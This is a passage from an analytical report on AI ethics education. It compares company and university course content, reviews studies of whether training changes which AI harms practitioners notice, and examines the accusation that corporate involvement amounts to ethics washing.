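The clearest mention of refusal is in a course written by Microsoft, so at least one company does teach people to say no. The seven-hour course, *Responsible AI Ethics and Data Practice*, is on Coursera's paid plan. It teaches learners to score a proposed use of AI against Microsoft's six principles and then choose whether to proceed, mitigate or reject. They also practise rejecting a dataset that lacks proof of consent.

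This kind of refusal is limited, though. Learners receive a form describing a use that someone else has proposed, and can reject that use if it fails Microsoft's principles. The outline doesn't include comparing the system with a solution that uses no AI, or asking the people it would affect whether they want it. In the final project, learners assemble a file to support a "defensible deployment recommendation". They could presumably recommend against deployment, but most of the skills in the outline are for getting a system through review.

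### How much an outline can show

Outlines are short and mainly exist to attract learners, so they can both understate and overstate what a course teaches. For example, Microsoft's free module *Embrace responsible AI principles and practices* has six learning objectives, such as describing the principles of responsible AI and setting up a governance system, and none of them names a risk from the MIT list. Yet one of its units, *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI*, names seven by the same rules, including unequal performance, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

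Reading the full text also reveals framing that an outline would not. Microsoft suggests that learners comply with privacy law by developing their own compliance technology or "working with a technology leader during the development of AI systems". It twice recommends its own Responsible AI Dashboard. These suggestions are sensible, and the dashboard may well be useful, but they present two kinds of risk as reasons to work with a company like Microsoft. The unit doesn't mention environmental harm or damage to jobs, though the module as a whole might, since another unit covers societal implications.

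The result also depends on which company courses are in the table, and IBM's column would look different with either of two others. IBM Skills Network's *AI Ethics*, a one-hour course with more than 10,900 enrolments, has a section on governance and ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards that investors use. It might therefore mention AI's energy use, which the NHS version's outcomes do not. IBM SkillsBuild's *Ethical Considerations for Using Generative AI* ends by introducing learners to the IBM AI risk atlas, the company's catalogue of AI risks, which covers many that the lesson does not.

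A course's readings might reveal more than its topics. Two courses could both have a module on privacy, but one might assign a newspaper investigation of a named company and the other a guide to writing a privacy policy. They would be identical in the MIT marking. A sponsor who wanted to avoid embarrassment would have more reason to care about the reading list than about the module titles. The LG course has 38 videos and 20 readings, but its Coursera page gives only the number of videos and readings in each module.

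Three outlines are also too few to show how who writes a course affects the risks it covers. The courses differ in audience, length and purpose as well as in who wrote them, so any difference between them could have several causes.

### University courses leave out many of the same risks

University teaching provides a better baseline, because researchers have surveyed dozens of syllabuses. In *More Than “If Time Allows”*, Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020) studied 31 standalone AI ethics classes at 22 American universities, and 20 technical AI classes with some ethics content at 12 universities. They grouped the topics into categories and counted how many classes covered each category.

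Bias was the most common topic in the 31 ethics classes, appearing in 87% of them. Automation and robots followed at 71%, then law and policy at 55%, while privacy was a separate topic in only 32%. Many of the classes discussed autonomous weapons, and others covered income inequality, propaganda, filter bubbles, robot rights or the possible existential threat from AI. Together, the classes covered at least five of the ten risks missing from the three outlines above. We would expect 31 classes with reading lists to cover more than three short descriptions, but they show that these topics fit into an ethics course when a teacher has a whole term and wants to include them.

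Many classes also assigned news articles, and many of these criticised Facebook, for example over its "people you may know" feature and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data from Facebook profiles. If company involvement narrows them, courses might drop this kind of criticism of companies first.

The 20 technical classes were much narrower. Their most common ethical topics were bias, fairness and privacy, which often seem to have been taught as mathematical problems, and three classes taught differential privacy. These topics closely resemble those in IBM's outline. Computer science departments chose much the same short list of risks that can be addressed technically for their own courses, so it is hard to treat the list as a sign of corporate authorship. It may just reflect how people who build machine learning systems see ethics, whoever employs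 them.

The courses in Garrett and colleagues' 2020 study almost entirely left out the environment. They described sustainability as absent from their data, although elsewhere in the paper they noted one technical class that mentioned it. Sustainability was also missing from the review of published AI ethics guidelines that they compared with the syllabuses, so the omission was not limited to teaching. Only one course mentioned accessibility for disabled people.

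Generative AI has since drawn wide press attention to data centres and their electricity use, but university courses have been slow to cover them. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) analysed 24 university syllabuses from 2023 to 2025 and found that nine of 285 coded topics, about 3%, concerned the environment, so at least 15 of the syllabuses had none. About two-thirds of the topics (194) concerned social effects such as bias, accountability and job security. Another 3% concerned the distant future, including superintelligence.

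Hooper found the syllabuses through Google, and nearly all came from research universities, so the sample can't represent university teaching in general. One researcher did the main coding, and a second scholar confirmed it with at least 70% agreement. Coding errors could change the exact figures, but hardly enough to make the environment's 3% a substantial share. The LG course gives the environment one module in ten, which by this crude measure is about three times its share in the university syllabuses.

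The most recent survey, *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026), covers 36 programmes at 21 American universities for people who will build or manage AI in hospitals. The programmes include degrees, certificates and executive courses. Two investigators coded each programme's public materials. Ethics appeared in the materials of 29 programmes (81%), and the environmental impact of computing appeared in none.

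The 81% figure may overstate how well the programmes cover ethics, because Giancotti and colleagues counted ethics as covered if any public document mentioned ethics, fairness, bias, privacy or regulatory compliance, and they did not grade depth. They checked separately whether programmes taught data provenance, meaning how health data are produced, who is missing from them and how that affects a model. Only eight programmes did, and 22 of the 29 that covered ethics did not.

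Some of the worst failures begin with data provenance. The paper gives the example of an algorithm that guided care for millions of American patients. Its designers used the cost of past care as a stand-in for how ill people were. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. A student who knew only that models should be accurate could have found its cost predictions good and missed the problem, because noticing it required asking what the data measured.

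The study found no courses on the environmental impact of AI on the programmes' websites. Programmes may teach topics that they don't advertise, but as the paper points out, universities tend to advertise whatever looks socially responsible. The coding also gave credit for any mention, so such a course would likely have been counted. The result of zero is therefore probably close to the truth for these 36 programmes, though they are not a random sample of health AI teaching.

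Courses can include a harm without explaining it. Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) mapped six courses in depth in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, which presents early results from a larger project. All six addressed harms such as bias, surveillance and job losses. But the more technical courses covered less about governance in practice, and the more critical ones often didn't explain how the technology produced the harm. Courses built around cases or projects connected technical and critical material best. This strengthens the argument for using companies' own cases, but only if companies are willing to share the ones that went badly.

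### Why courses without a sponsor also leave things out

Universities were leaving out the environment, and their technical classes were reducing ethics to bias and privacy, long before the current wave of company courses, so something other than direct sponsorship must explain much of the pattern.

Teaching habit is a strong candidate for explaining why courses present ethics as compliance. Giancotti and colleagues argue that health AI inherited its way of teaching from computer science, which treats data as a neutral input and ethics as "a compliance layer added after the technical core". On this account, the compliance framing can come from the order in which teachers present a subject, without any commercial pressure. The instructors' own training fits this explanation, since people mostly teach what they know. Of 92 named instructors, 70 came from computing, data science or statistics,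 and three from the social sciences or humanities.

This can't be the whole explanation, because 14 of the 24 syllabuses in Hooper's sample came from outside science and engineering departments. Even if the nine environmental topics had come from nine different courses among these 14, at least five would have left the subject out. Philosophers and lawyers have their own habits, and AI ethics developed around harms to people. A concern for compliance doesn't explain the gap either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, so a course that followed the law closely would have a reason to mention the environment. The health programmes are American, however, and may pay little attention to European rules.

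Time is a simpler constraint. Most of the technical classes that Garrett and colleagues studied left ethics to the last two sessions, and one listed it as a topic to discuss "if time allows". Even these classes did more than most, since an earlier survey they drew on had found that only 12% of technical courses in AI, machine learning and data science mentioned an ethical topic. A lecturer with one session to spare will probably choose bias, because it has famous examples, a large literature and exercises students can do on a laptop. Concentration of power has none of those advantages. One-hour online courses face the same constraint, whoever writes them.

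Some omissions are avoidable, though. Giancotti and colleagues report that students in one MIT course work with intensive care doctors to learn how the data in a medical record are produced. A course at the University of Florida devotes a semester to whose data developers use and how biased data lead to discrimination. Both teach students about health AI within ordinary university constraints, so other programmes could do something similar.

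The job market is the hardest cause to separate from company influence. Universities have expanded AI teaching partly because industry and governments want technical staff, and students choose courses they think will get them hired. Employers who need people to run bias scans and fill in risk assessments create demand for courses in those tasks. Microsoft's paid course openly prepares students for this work. It leads towards a professional certificate, and its final project is a portfolio piece modelled on the documents that corporate governance teams prepare. A university with no sponsor might design a similar assignment to help its graduates compete for the same jobs.

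Companies would then shape what students learn about risk simply by hiring them. Comparing sponsored with unsponsored courses would not reveal this influence, because both kinds prepare students for the same employers. It would be more likely to reveal a sponsor's specific preferences, such as a recommendation for its own tool or a lack of readings that criticise it.

Evidence for any of these causes is thin. The surveys rely on course documents, and none asked teachers why they left a topic out. The habit explanation for health AI is an interpretation of the results, and the paper did not test it against time or student demand. More importantly for the question of sponsorship, none of the surveys recorded who paid for each course or whether a company had a say in it. Some of the university courses in these samples may have had commercial support, so they can't be assumed to show what courses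 cover without company involvement.

Technology money doesn't always have the same effect, either. The study by Garrett and colleagues, which called for broader ethics teaching and noted the many readings critical of Facebook, was partly funded by a programme backed by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Neither was selling the universities a product the courses would teach, which may be why the money did no visible harm.

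Giancotti and colleagues plan to repeat their survey every year, and they could test this better by also asking which companies support each programme and whether any of them helps to choose the content. About 15 programmes with sponsors and 15 without would usually be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one in the earlier example, eight in ten against three in ten, by conventional statistical standards. If the figures were eight in ten and six in ten, the survey would need about 80 of each. The present sample of 36 could reveal a large effect of sponsorship if about half the programmes had sponsors, but it would probably miss a modest one.

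## Does training change which AI harms practitioners notice?

A course's content matters only if it changes what learners see or do afterwards. A few researchers have tested this in computing by giving engineers or students a code of ethics, a document or a set of lessons, then observing how they handle a problem. The tests are mostly small, and the two best-designed ones date from 2018 and 2020. Overall, the tests are better evidence of how people respond to ethics material than of how they respond to today's AI.

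Training could help people notice more harms, or it could only make them better at finding the harms on a list. It could also help them notice a harm they have no power to address. Researchers who count only the listed harms would mistake a narrow lesson for a good one, and if they look only at what people do at work, they might miss harms that people noticed but could not act on.

### A code of ethics and a news story

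The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics as a basis for decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it works that way. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the rest. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then decided what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to take company code home on a personal drive.

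The code made no significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. There, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write software that evaded a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not.

The study compared the code with a general reminder about ethics, so it can't show that a code is no better than nothing. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of roughly 27 percentage points or more in any one situation. Each description set out the dilemma and offered two ways to resolve it, so the study measured what participants decided, not whether they noticed the dilemma. A code might still help someone recognise a dilemma that nobody has pointed out.

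A news story seemed to matter more than the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned after the questionnaire that they had recognised Dieselgate had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues did not control who knew the story, and students who follow such news may be more careful to begin with. But if memorable cases work better than principles, a sponsored course that left out stories critical of companies would lose some of its most effective material.

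*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) compared practitioners who received vivid "sticky stories" about responsible AI (RAI) with a baseline group. Some participants worked for organisations with compulsory harm assessments and formal reviews, which they often found bureaucratic. The three people with this background in the baseline group mostly kept treating the task as a formality, and named only surface-level harms and routine fixes. One asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" Some participants with the same background who received the stories began to connect the harms to gaps in their own work.

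This is the most direct evidence that a compliance framing can go with a narrower view of harm. But the three people brought that attitude from their employers, so the evidence doesn't show that training caused it. The paper also reports a much larger shift in learning among newcomers who read the stories, but treats this as anecdotal because the sample was too small for statistics.

### A document that prompted engineers to notice

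The best test of noticing itself is in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020), a University of Maryland dissertation. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers, eight of them students, a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to recognise the faces of repeat offenders and eventually detect "suspicious behavior". The engineers had about 25 minutes to plan how to use a sample of 171 photographs, most of which appeared to show white men.

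Boyd had planted four problems in the brief:

- The people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to this use.
- Shoppers would lose privacy.
- The system might work worse for some groups.
- It might punish people for crimes they had not committed.

Eleven randomly chosen engineers also received a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was made, what it contains and what its limits are. All participants thought aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and asking directly about ethical or legal issues only at the end.

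Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging, but in groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about bias and policing.

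By the end of the interviews, all but one of the 23 participants had named at least one issue. Most could recognise a problem when asked, so the datasheet may mainly have reminded them of things they already knew. One engineer skimmed it and joked that most of it was irrelevant to the task. Then the engineer reached the answer that nobody had analysed the effect on the people photographed. "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said, and began to think beyond the immediate task.

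The datasheet mentioned two of the four planted problems, the imbalance in the photographs and the uncertainty about consent, but not the shoppers' privacy or the prediction of crime. Across both groups, engineers raised biased training data far more often than any other issue, and very few questioned the plan to predict crime. Engineers without the datasheet also concentrated on bias, so the datasheet can't have been the only reason for that focus.

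The datasheet may have affected the remedies people considered. All four engineers who suggested replacing the dataset had the datasheet. One engineer who considered stopping the project did not have it, nor did the one who noticed the most issues. This could be chance, given the small numbers, but it is what we'd expect if a document about data led people to see the trouble as a data problem.

How much a datasheet helps also depends on who fills it in. Boyd knew what was wrong with the photographs and included some of it in the datasheet. Researchers asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer datasheet questions. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports that the company's documentation practices were "largely ad hoc and myopic". An engineer who trusted a datasheet produced this way might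 check the data less carefully than one who had no datasheet.

### Ethics lessons in computing degrees

Universities have tested longer lessons, though with weaker study designs. In 2024, the University of Colorado Boulder added ethics to the lectures, homework and project of a graduate machine learning course. Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari surveyed the students in the first and last weeks (*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, 2025). They rated 28 statements about AI and wrote about three imaginary systems, including one that sorted CVs and sent only the top ten candidates to interview.

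The ratings did not change significantly, perhaps partly because the students already agreed strongly that designers should consider ethics. The range of concerns in their essays did not change significantly either, with an average of 1.69 themes at the start and 1.74 at the end. The students did discuss their concerns in slightly more depth, moving from 1.40 to 1.60 on a scale where 1 is a superficial mention and 2 is a detailed description.

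The way the study coded students' concerns could have hidden some broadening. Jayapal and colleagues sorted the concerns into seven themes, one of which covered social, ethical and organisational risks together. A student who wrote about job losses in January and algorithmic monoculture in May might have shown no change. The study also had no comparison group, only 33 of the 86 students answered both surveys, and the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had used generative AI to write the essays. They left fairness out of the analysis because pairs of coders agreed on its depth only about half the time.

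Few AI ethics courses, whether run by companies or not, have even this much evidence behind them. Wiese, Patil and colleagues, in *AI ethics education* (2025), reviewed teaching from 2018 to early 2023 and found that many courses did not assess learning with well-supported methods. Zhang, Suresh and Netter, in *Designing Stakeholder-Based Pedagogy for AI Ethics Education* (2025), interviewed 14 instructors at three private American universities who asked students to consider the people that AI systems affect. Some instructors had students argue in the role of an affected person, such as an artist whose work a company had copied, and found that this held students' attention. But the instructors were unsure how to assess what students had learned.

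### How materials direct attention

Most people who build AI will never take a graduate course in its ethics, but many will download an ethics toolkit, which might contain software, worksheets or a checklist. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies, to find out what each treated as an ethical problem, who was supposed to deal with it and what work that involved. Their findings suggest how a toolkit can direct its user's attention.

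Kits begin by defining the problem as harm to people, risk to the organisation or compliance with the law. One kit for governments, for example, describes itself as a "risk management framework". Audit-AI, which looks for discriminatory patterns in data and predictions, cites the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule in the hiring example. Its users therefore see the problem framed as compliance before they look at any data.

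Most of the 27 kits were for technical staff, and 11 included open-source code. A recruiter who suspects that a hiring tool measures nothing useful can't do much with a code library, and a rejected applicant can do even less, so the problems they would have noticed never enter the process.

Many of the kits place the ethical work within the usual steps of collecting data, training a model and monitoring it. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, examined 938 entries in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The 24 quality marks and certification schemes among them similarly dealt mostly with testing and monitoring, and much less with planning and design. Anyone who starts looking for harms at the testing stage has missed the easiest time to ask whether to build the system at all.

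When suggesting what to do about a problem, many of the 27 kits urged users to consult the people an AI system affects, but gave little guidance on how. Those people could supply information but not change the design. The kits tended to assume that a data scientist or a team could change important decisions, and overlooked managers, deadlines and office politics. A user could therefore complete every step and consider only problems that a technical team could fix by itself.

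Toolkits can instead start with the people AI systems affect. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, for example, gives community groups questions to ask officials and vendors. Wong and colleagues studied the content of toolkits, not their users, so their evidence is about what the kits encourage people to see. Their collection included kits from universities and non-profits, and the technical emphasis was not limited to the companies' kits. One of the three researchers worked at Microsoft Research, but the team still criticised Microsoft's kits.

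*Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 people who worked on AI products and 24 who had created training for them, across 16 organisations. Some practitioners had compulsory training, but many taught themselves by searching company files, reading papers or following people on social media. What they found depended on the terms they already knew. One educator pointed out that a new colleague might not know that the company now filed its lessons under "responsible AI" instead of "fairness".

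The training materials mostly taught learners to measure and fix problems computationally, and to use toolkits or follow the company's own review process. A learner might search for "fairness", find a lesson on fairness metrics, and then learn which form to fill in. Each step is useful, but none would lead the learner to ask who wanted the system in the first place.

However, the interviewees themselves criticised the narrowness of the materials. They wanted to learn more about how AI affects people in their social circumstances, though they found that this could conflict with their organisations' priorities. Training that leans towards compliance evidently doesn't stop everyone who takes it from noticing what it leaves out. But Madaio and colleagues recruited practitioners who already had experience of responsible AI work, and beginners may be less able to tell what is missing. Five of the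 seven researchers were at Google Research, so the finding that industry training is narrow came largely from inside the industry.

Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025), in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry, and found that colleagues also learn from each other outside formal training, while they work. A sceptical colleague might weaken the effect of a sponsored course, while a whole team that took it together might reinforce it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, cites 15 papers that stress the importance of companies' internal training, but the two studies of industry educators did not measure what learners noticed before and after a course.

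### Noticing a harm without the power to act

Engineers often notice harms without any course. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concern, raised by 17 people, was military uses, which were missing from all three of the course outlines compared earlier. Privacy, advertising and surveillance came next. People with concerns were more likely to reply, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common such concerns are.

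Whether practitioners could get a concern addressed depended largely on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a fault in a simulation of construction cranes, and the employer, nervous after several serious accidents, investigated and found a data entry error. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, objected to the business model but said this was hardly a concern one could raise, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business". Money worries, immigration status, workplace culture and company incentives also limited what people felt able to do.

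Employers in these accounts found deployable risks easiest to deal with. Staff could learn from this which concerns are worth raising, even without taking a course. A narrow syllabus might therefore do less damage than critics fear, because staff are already learning the same lesson at work.

Practitioners can also notice harms too late. More than half of 421 developers in a 2024 survey by Norwegian researchers had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Such people may need advice on how to object, whom to tell and when to refuse more than they need a longer list of harms. Widder and colleagues recommend that ethics programmes help practitioners not only spot issues but also build the collective power to resolve them. A company that co-designs a course for its own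 customers or staff has an obvious reason to prefer teaching them to spot issues over helping them build that power.

### What checklists get done

A good reply to this criticism of checklists is that open discussion often doesn't happen. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes of conduct are poor guides for engineers and that teams should deliberate about ethics as they build. For example, a team asked for a way to keep birds off a property should set out the options and weigh them ethically. That is sensible, but the paper also acknowledges that software engineers usually have no specific education in ethics. Without a rule, a busy team may choose the cheapest option.

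Voluntary effort is also unreliable. Of 26 practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Some described stress, and work was missed when nobody was sure whose role it was. A formal duty to assess a system makes the task part of someone's job and gives them a reason to delay a launch. It also makes it a little easier for an engineer to challenge a manager, because asking a manager to obey the law is easier than asking them to share a moral worry.

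Checklists can support discussion. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, found that adapting a fairness checklist to a team's circumstances may help the team develop a shared language about fairness, though it also raised tensions over who owned the process. In Boyd's interviews, a few simple questions got almost everyone to name a problem. Boyd warns that people asked the same question at every meeting may get into the habit of answering no, and suggests asking at irregular intervals.

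The studies support using checklists more than they support teaching only checklists. A compulsory list ensures that somebody looks for harms, which is an improvement on an optional conversation, but the bored participants in the sticky stories test also had compulsory assessments. Prégent and Grinbaum's deliberately incomplete checklist, which their trainees debate in groups, is a reasonable compromise, and a company course could do the same.

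### The experiment that would test sponsorship

None of these studies compared learners from sponsored and unsponsored AI ethics courses, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether company involvement narrows what people notice. Comparing existing courses would not settle the question, because they differ in too many other ways. Researchers could better test this by choosing at random which courses have a company involved.

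Researchers could recruit 20 experienced teachers to each write a two-hour lesson on hiring software, with the same brief and fee. Ten randomly chosen teachers would work with an employee of a company that sells such software, who would have a say in the aims, cases and final quiz. The other ten would work with an independent expert, so that every teacher had the same amount of help. The researchers would then randomly assign 800 recruiters, lawyers and engineers to the lessons, 40 to each. Another group would take the test before any lesson, to show whether a co-designed lesson is better than none. Half the learners in the lessons designed with the company would see the company's name, to show whether knowing about the sponsor makes a difference.

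Two weeks later, everyone would receive a file on the hiring tool from the first example and write down what they would want to know before their employer bought it. The researchers would not mention ethics at first. They would then ask more direct questions, as Boyd did, and finally ask each person to recommend buying the tool, buying it with conditions or rejecting it.

Markers who didn't know which lesson a person had taken would check the answers against a list fixed in advance. It would include statistical significance, validity, the right to contest a rejection, monoculture and the option of using no tool. Recording only whether each point appears would avoid much of the trouble that Jayapal's coders had with judging depth. The researchers would also record which points each lesson had taught. The results could then come out in several ways:

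- Learners from the company's lessons might raise as many of the points they were taught, but fewer of the others. That would be narrowing.
- They might raise fewer points at first but just as many when asked directly. The lesson would then have changed what came to mind, not what they knew.
- They might raise the same points but recommend buying the tool more often. That would be an effect on practice without a narrower view of risk.

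About 42 learners per group would usually be enough to detect an effect of sponsorship as large as the one Boyd's datasheet seemed to have. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 50% versus 40%, would take about 390 per group, and somewhat more because people who take the same lesson tend to give similar answers. With 800 learners, the study could therefore detect a moderate effect but might miss a slight one. To learn about practice, the researchers could ask participants six months later which questions they had actually put to vendors.

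The company's employees would know that researchers were watching and might behave better than usual. Finding equally broad lessons would therefore be only modest reassurance about ordinary sponsorship, but a clear gap despite the scrutiny would be hard to dismiss.

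## Is company involvement in AI ethics a form of ethics washing?

Critics accused technology companies of ethics washing several years before most of today's AI ethics courses began. They were mainly criticizing corporate principles, advisory boards and research grants, so not all of their arguments apply to teaching.

### Where the accusation comes from

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, complained that companies and governments had turned to ethics as an easy alternative to law. He gave the example of a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept stressing how ethically the company acted. The speaker blamed the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning ethics guidelines based on the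 EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of calling on companies to respect the Charter itself. People cannot go to court to enforce a guideline, as they can with a right.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused technology firms of funding academic work on AI ethics to stall regulation by creating an illusion of action, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

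In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame gives an insider's account of such funding, based on 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame distinguishes voluntary principles, laws that require technical adjustments without hurting profits much, and laws that restrict or ban a technology. Ochigame argues that companies accept the first two but resist the third, and that most well-funded research on "ethical AI" suits them because it goes no further than technical adjustments. For example, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a facial recognition law that required tests for bias, a milder measure than the bans four American cities had passed. Ochigame suspects that some large firms even prefer a mild law to none, because they can easily afford the staff to comply with it.

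Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded it in 2016, and the Media Lab joined. In 2018 the Partnership drafted a statement on a California bill that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of software to score defendants before trial. The draft listed minimum requirements for using the software responsibly, such as checking the data for bias and training users. Ochigame and three colleagues objected because their own research had led them to oppose the software altogether. The Partnership's staff then added that many experts believed courts should never detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame points out that this concession was easy because none of the major member companies sold such software.

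This is the account of one participant, Ochigame, who had volunteered with a group that campaigns to abolish prisons. But the article quotes internal emails, and the lab's director, Joichi Ito, made much the same complaint in private. He wrote to a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say".

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people working on ethics inside the technology industry. They use the term "ethics owners" for staff responsible for ethics, often across several divisions. They found that the industry's commitment to ethics could be absorbed into its older commitments, including meritocracy (the most skilled people should decide), technological solutionism (technology can solve social problems) and market fundamentalism (markets know best). An ethics owner who shares these beliefs will tend to look for a technical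 remedy that experts can design and customers will accept, even if no manager asks for one.

### Three accusations under one name

Critics use "ethics washing" to accuse companies of at least three different things: making an insincere show of ethics, using ethics to delay laws, and what might be called confinement, in which people do sincere work but only on questions the company can accept.

The bluntest accusation is that a company's interest in ethics is insincere. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a Biopolitical Philosophy blog post, contends that companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects, while refusing any change that would slow development or reduce profits. Critics who make this accusation have to show that the company doesn't mean what it says, which outsiders can rarely do. Insincerity also matters less to learners than it may seem, because a company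 that cared only about its image could still fund an excellent course if it left the teachers alone.

Delaying a law also counts as ethics washing only if the company acts in bad faith, presenting something as ethics that it values mainly as a way to put off regulation. A company that openly argues against a new law is lobbying, and one that sincerely believes its principles make the law unnecessary may be right or wrong, but neither is ethics washing for that reason alone. The accusation fits today's courses rather poorly, because many of them teach AI law and sell better when there is more AI law to teach. Metzinger's fear also hasn't come true in Europe, where the AI Act is in force, although nobody can know what the Act would have looked like without the companies' efforts. A course could still help to delay a law if its sponsor told legislators that training had already dealt with the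 problem.

Company involvement can limit which ethical questions researchers study even when everyone acts in good faith. Ochigame describes how Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, became lead author of a 2012 paper that arguably founded research on algorithmic fairness. Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and her managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was developing a new advertising system and would profit from offering a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes that Dwork's intentions were honest. A colleague who asked whether companies should target advertisements at individuals at all would presumably have received less encouragement, which could have kept the question from being studied without anyone forbidding it.

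Teaching is especially open to ethics washing by omission, because anyone who plans a course has to leave most things out. A two-hour lesson on hiring software can skip the question of whether to buy any without saying anything false. A company's engineers will suggest cases they know and are allowed to discuss in public, which tend to be problems they solved. A lecturer who wants the company back next year may gladly accept those cases. The resulting lesson would look much like the company course outlines, which name plenty of harms but mostly present them as things to manage.

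A company can narrow the ethical questions it considers without ethics washing. If Microsoft used Dwork's research to make its advertising fairer, its conduct changed, so "washing" is the wrong word even if the company had narrowed the question. University courses also had many of the same gaps as company courses, so a gap alone is weak evidence of a sponsor's influence. A critic has to show that a course's limits follow the sponsor's interests more closely than chance, habit or lack of time would explain.

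Some critics think the pattern is deliberate. Tafani argues in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* that technology giants evade democratic control by turning political issues into technical ones. Companies may well benefit from this, but that doesn't show that they planned it.

### Replies to the critics

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is increasing, but argues that critics have wrongly begun to trivialise moral philosophy itself, which Bietti calls "ethics bashing". These critics treat ethics as a public relations façade, a rival to political organising, or academic theory that is no help with practical problems. In Bietti's view, companies and their critics both reduce ethics to an instrument, such as an ethics board or a self-regulatory scheme. Bietti instead sees ethics as a form of inquiry that people can use to question any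 practice or policy, including self-regulation.

Bietti's defense of moral inquiry is a good argument against replacing ethics courses with courses on law alone. When the American rules on hiring tools weakened, a learner who had also studied what employers owe applicants would still have had a reason to question an unvalidated tool. But that defense does not cover everything companies teach as ethics. A course that consists of a company's principles and a form for applying them presents ethics as the kind of ready-made tool Bietti objects to.

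Another reply is that critics are too lenient on everyone except companies. Harcourt (2026), interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warns in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can obscure our own responsibility for the values and behaviours these systems embody. The same could be said of courses. A university that adopts free software without asking who will write the exercises shares the blame for a narrow course, as does an employer that buys the shortest certificate available.

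Companies may also have motives that the critics overlook. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, compared the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms with the firms' job advertisements, publications and patents. They argue that firms adopt such principles to attract AI scientists, who strongly favour responsible practices and can choose between employers. Such principles are still a kind of display, but they are aimed partly at future staff, who will find out whether the company meant them. This explanation works less well for courses for nurses or judges, whom an AI company has little reason to recruit.

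Companies can also fairly complain that they look negligent if they teach no ethics and are accused of ethics washing if they teach some. To judge them fairly, critics need to decide in advance what they would accept as an honest ethics course.

### Evidence that would tell a washed course from an honest one

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical approach seriously:

- It involves everyone with a stake, early and regularly.
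- It provides for independent outside oversight.
- It makes the reasons for decisions transparent.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them over others.
- It does not let ethics replace fundamental or human rights.
- It states how its commitments relate to existing law, especially when the two conflict.

Wagner wrote these six criteria for designing and developing technology, but most would also suit a course. They are mainly about how an organisation arranges its ethics, so a company could meet all six and still produce a narrow syllabus. An accusation of ethics washing and an accusation of narrow teaching therefore need separate evidence.

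| Accusation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere display | The company advertises the course while its own product teams ignore the methods it teaches | The company changes or cancels a product because of something the course teaches |
| Delay of law | The company cites the course to legislators as a reason not to regulate | The course explains the case for laws that the company opposes |
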